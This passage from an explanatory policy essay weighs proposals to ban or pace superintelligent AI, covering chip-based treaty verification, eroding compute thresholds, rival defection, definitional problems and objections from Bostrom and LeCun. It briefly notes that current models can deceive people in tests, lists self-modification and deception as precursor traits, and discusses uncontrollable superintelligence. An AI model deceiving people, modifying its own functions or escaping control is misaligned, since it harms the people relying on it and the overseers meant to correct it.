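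Mauricio Baker and colleagues conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods to verify compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and interviews with staff. They add that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. A government that signed a ban next year would at first have to rely on cruder checks.

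### Enrichment plants and software

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI as a whole to fall in their dead zone, where adequate inspections would reveal too much. Applying their two properties to each part of AI separately gives a different result. A ban depends on distinguishing forbidden work from permitted work, whether or not the work is military.

| Layer | Can outsiders recognise forbidden work? | What else would inspections reveal? | Closest parallel |
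|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Usually | Trade secrets of a few manufacturers | Enrichment plants |
| Training runs | Their size, but not their purpose | Customers' data and possibly military work | Enrichment plants that also do much other work |
| Model weights | Rarely | Most of a company's main asset | Software |
| Algorithms | Rarely | A company's whole research programme | Software |
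| Uses | Only when they have visible effects | Anything that its users do with AI | Software |

Chip factories resemble enrichment plants because they are few, expensive and slow to build. Data centres resemble them less, because a large one may process hospital records, bank accounts and army logistics on neighbouring machines, and inspectors might see all of it. Monitoring devices that report only the size and type of a computation would reduce this problem, much as the X-ray device at the Soviet missile factory did.

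Weights are the clearest example of software that is hard to contain. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), for anyone to download and modify. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a portable drive. If a developer released a forbidden model this way, inspectors could not recover all the copies. Algorithms are even harder to contain, because a researcher can remember one. A ban would therefore have to stop dangerous models before they existed, and the only reliable way anyone has proposed to do that is to control computing hardware. However, hardware controls become less effective as algorithms improve.

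### How a fixed threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, or about 2.8 × 10²³ if it falls by a factor of six. A limit fixed at 10²⁵ operations would then allow models far more capable than those it originally stopped.

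Estimates of this rate vary widely. OpenAI researchers calculated in 2020 that progress in image recognition had cut the computation needed by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI's 2024 study of language models found a halving about every eight months, which implies a factor of 2.8 a year, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed about four in January 2025, and a later Epoch analysis comparing models across many benchmarks suggested about six.

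| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after 2 years | Needed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10²³ | 9.8 × 10²¹ |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

The draft treaty's exemption for small clusters would erode in the same way. Today, sixteen H100s need five years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency tripled each year, after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 200 days, or in about 50 days if efficiency rose sixfold each year.

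These projections may be too pessimistic about a world with a ban. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains appear only at large scale and that small models have improved much more slowly. Researchers also need large experiments to find out which ideas work, and a ban would stop many of these experiments. But developers can train a small model on a larger model's answers, and can improve a model after its main training in ways that a limit on that training may not cover.

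Governments could lower the threshold regularly, as members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits. S. 2938, a separate Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley in 2025, applies to systems above 10²⁶ operations and lets the Secretary of Energy propose another definition for Congress to approve, according to a summary by Congress Docket. But that procedure may be slow, and a lower threshold covers more people. A limit of 10²⁵ operations affects a few dozen companies, while one of 10²² would affect university laboratories and many small firms. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

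### Whether rivals would defect

The most common objection is that China or another rival would continue in secret while the United States stopped. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

Supporters reply that nobody wins a race to build something that its makers cannot control. *The Manhattan Trap* calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to do so. Whether this is right depends on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence is. Suppose a government values its own controlled superintelligence at 1, a world without superintelligence at 0.6, a rival's controlled superintelligence at 0.2 and a disaster at 0. Suppose also that any attempt to build superintelligence has a probability p of ending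 in disaster.

If the rival keeps to a ban, the government gets 0.6 by complying too and an average of 1 − p by cheating successfully, so it prefers to comply when the risk, p, is above 40%. If it expects the rival to cheat, racing gives it an even chance of winning, worth 0.6 × (1 − p), while holding back is worth only 0.2 × (1 − p), so it races however high the risk is. If it thinks p is 10%, it will want to cheat even when the rival complies, unless inspectors are likely to catch it. If getting caught leaves the government with 0.4, inspectors would need a greater than 60% chance of catching it in time.

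The reply therefore works only if leaders come to believe the risk is very high or if verification is good. Trump evidently does not believe the risk is that high. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", although Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests that he was using the word to mean AI in general.

The objection is strongest against a long freeze by one country. The best Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a two-year American freeze would probably give up the lead, even allowing for the help Chinese developers get from studying American models. The bill directs the government to seek an international ban and to use export controls in the meantime, but its freeze would not depend on an agreement. A ban that took effect only once China had joined would avoid this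 risk, but it would let both countries continue until then.

### Defining what is forbidden

Critics also say that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough for a criminal law, and the sponsors have had trouble defining it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 3 September summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September the definition required a system to exceed humans "across most domains" (Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). Models already on sale arguably met the first version. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, an ability that no laboratory can safely test directly.

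Laws often avoid problems of definition by regulating something easier to measure. A speed limit applies to every driver because no single speed defines dangerous driving, and a compute threshold works the same way. Defining superintelligence by its intended purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons, would not help because a company could build it by accident while trying to make a better assistant.

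The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Evaluators can test for these, but the bill, read literally, could forbid much of what companies sell today. Many current models can deceive people in tests, and Anthropic's evaluators already thought in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons. Clear thresholds could narrow the list, so this problem is a reason to rewrite the bill rather than give up on a ban.

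### Secret projects and the power to stop them

Some critics fear that a ban would lead developers to work in secret, where nobody would check the safety of their systems. But a secret project could not recruit openly, buy chips in bulk or sell products to pay for its next model, so it would probably advance more slowly than today's companies do. A government could work under these limits more easily than a company, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Secret state projects are therefore the greater worry, and they would become easier over time as the computation needed fell.

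Enforcing a prohibition would take a great deal of power. Inspectors would have to track chips across the world, and officials would decide which research was legal. The people who ran such a system could abuse it, for example by exempting their own military projects. Supporters can point out that the rules would directly affect few people at first, since almost nobody has the threshold number of 16 H100 chips at home, but this argument weakens as the threshold falls.

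Limits on research would also face constitutional obstacles in the United States, where a federal judge ruled in the encryption cases that source code is protected speech. Nuclear secrecy law is a partial precedent for such limits. It treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, and in 1979 a court temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A ban that regulated hardware but not publication would be easier to defend in court, though it would lose effectiveness faster.

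### The cost of waiting

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he expects the technology to help with medical breakthroughs. But if curing ageing or most cancers required superintelligence, a ban would deny people enormous benefits.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers that case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's 8.2 billion. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and all that matters is the number of deaths among people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

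That threshold is low for the first years of delay, when safety researchers might learn a lot, but a permanent ban would eventually fail to meet it. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. Anyone who gives those lives much weight should accept a far longer delay. Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly to very capable systems and then perhaps pause briefly before the last step, which is closer to pacing than to any of the proposed bans.

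### Whether a ban is premature

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has compared regulating superintelligence now to trying in 1925 to regulate transatlantic flights at near the speed of sound, before anyone had invented the jet engine. He argues that engineers made jets safe by building them and fixing what went wrong, and that nobody could have written useful safety rules beforehand. Alfred Mahan made a similar point when he opposed a ban on gas shells in 1899.

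The comparison with aviation is weak because engineers can make the next airliner safer after a fatal crash, but an uncontrollable superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Regulators in 1925 also had no reason to expect jets within a few years, while AI developers are openly trying to build superintelligence and already use AI to speed up their research. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. An early ban also takes less away from people, because nobody depends on a product that hasn't been built.

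LeCun's objection is stronger against the freeze than against the ban. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would do little harm, because nobody is close to building it. A freeze at 10²⁵ operations would stop companies from improving useful language models but barely reduce the danger, which he thinks is remote. It might not even cover the method that eventually produces superintelligence, if that method needs less computation than language models do.

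### The same objections applied to pacing

Pacing also works less well when a rival refuses to take part. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that shared standards are essential so that careful developers are not at a disadvantage. But a company or country loses less ground by waiting briefly than by accepting a ban, so it can take that risk with less trust in its rivals.

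Limits on superintelligence are about as hard to define as a ban. Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold of capability. Somebody would have to measure how intelligent a system is compared with people, which critics say the drafters of a ban cannot do.

The other objections are weaker against pacing. Useful products would arrive months late instead of never, and Anthropic's waiting period doesn't require anyone to censor research or track every chip. If LeCun is right, the loss would be small. Pacing does less than a verified ban would to stop a secret state project, but it also gives researchers less reason to work in secret. Unlike a ban, however, pacing still leads to superintelligence, and if nobody finds a way to control such a system, the extra months only postpone the disaster.

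Pacing can also be harder to verify than a ban. Inspectors could detect a large forbidden training run from the chips and electricity it uses. But to check that a company waits 14 days before using a new model in its research, they would need records available only inside the company, showing which model its engineers used, on which days and for which tasks.
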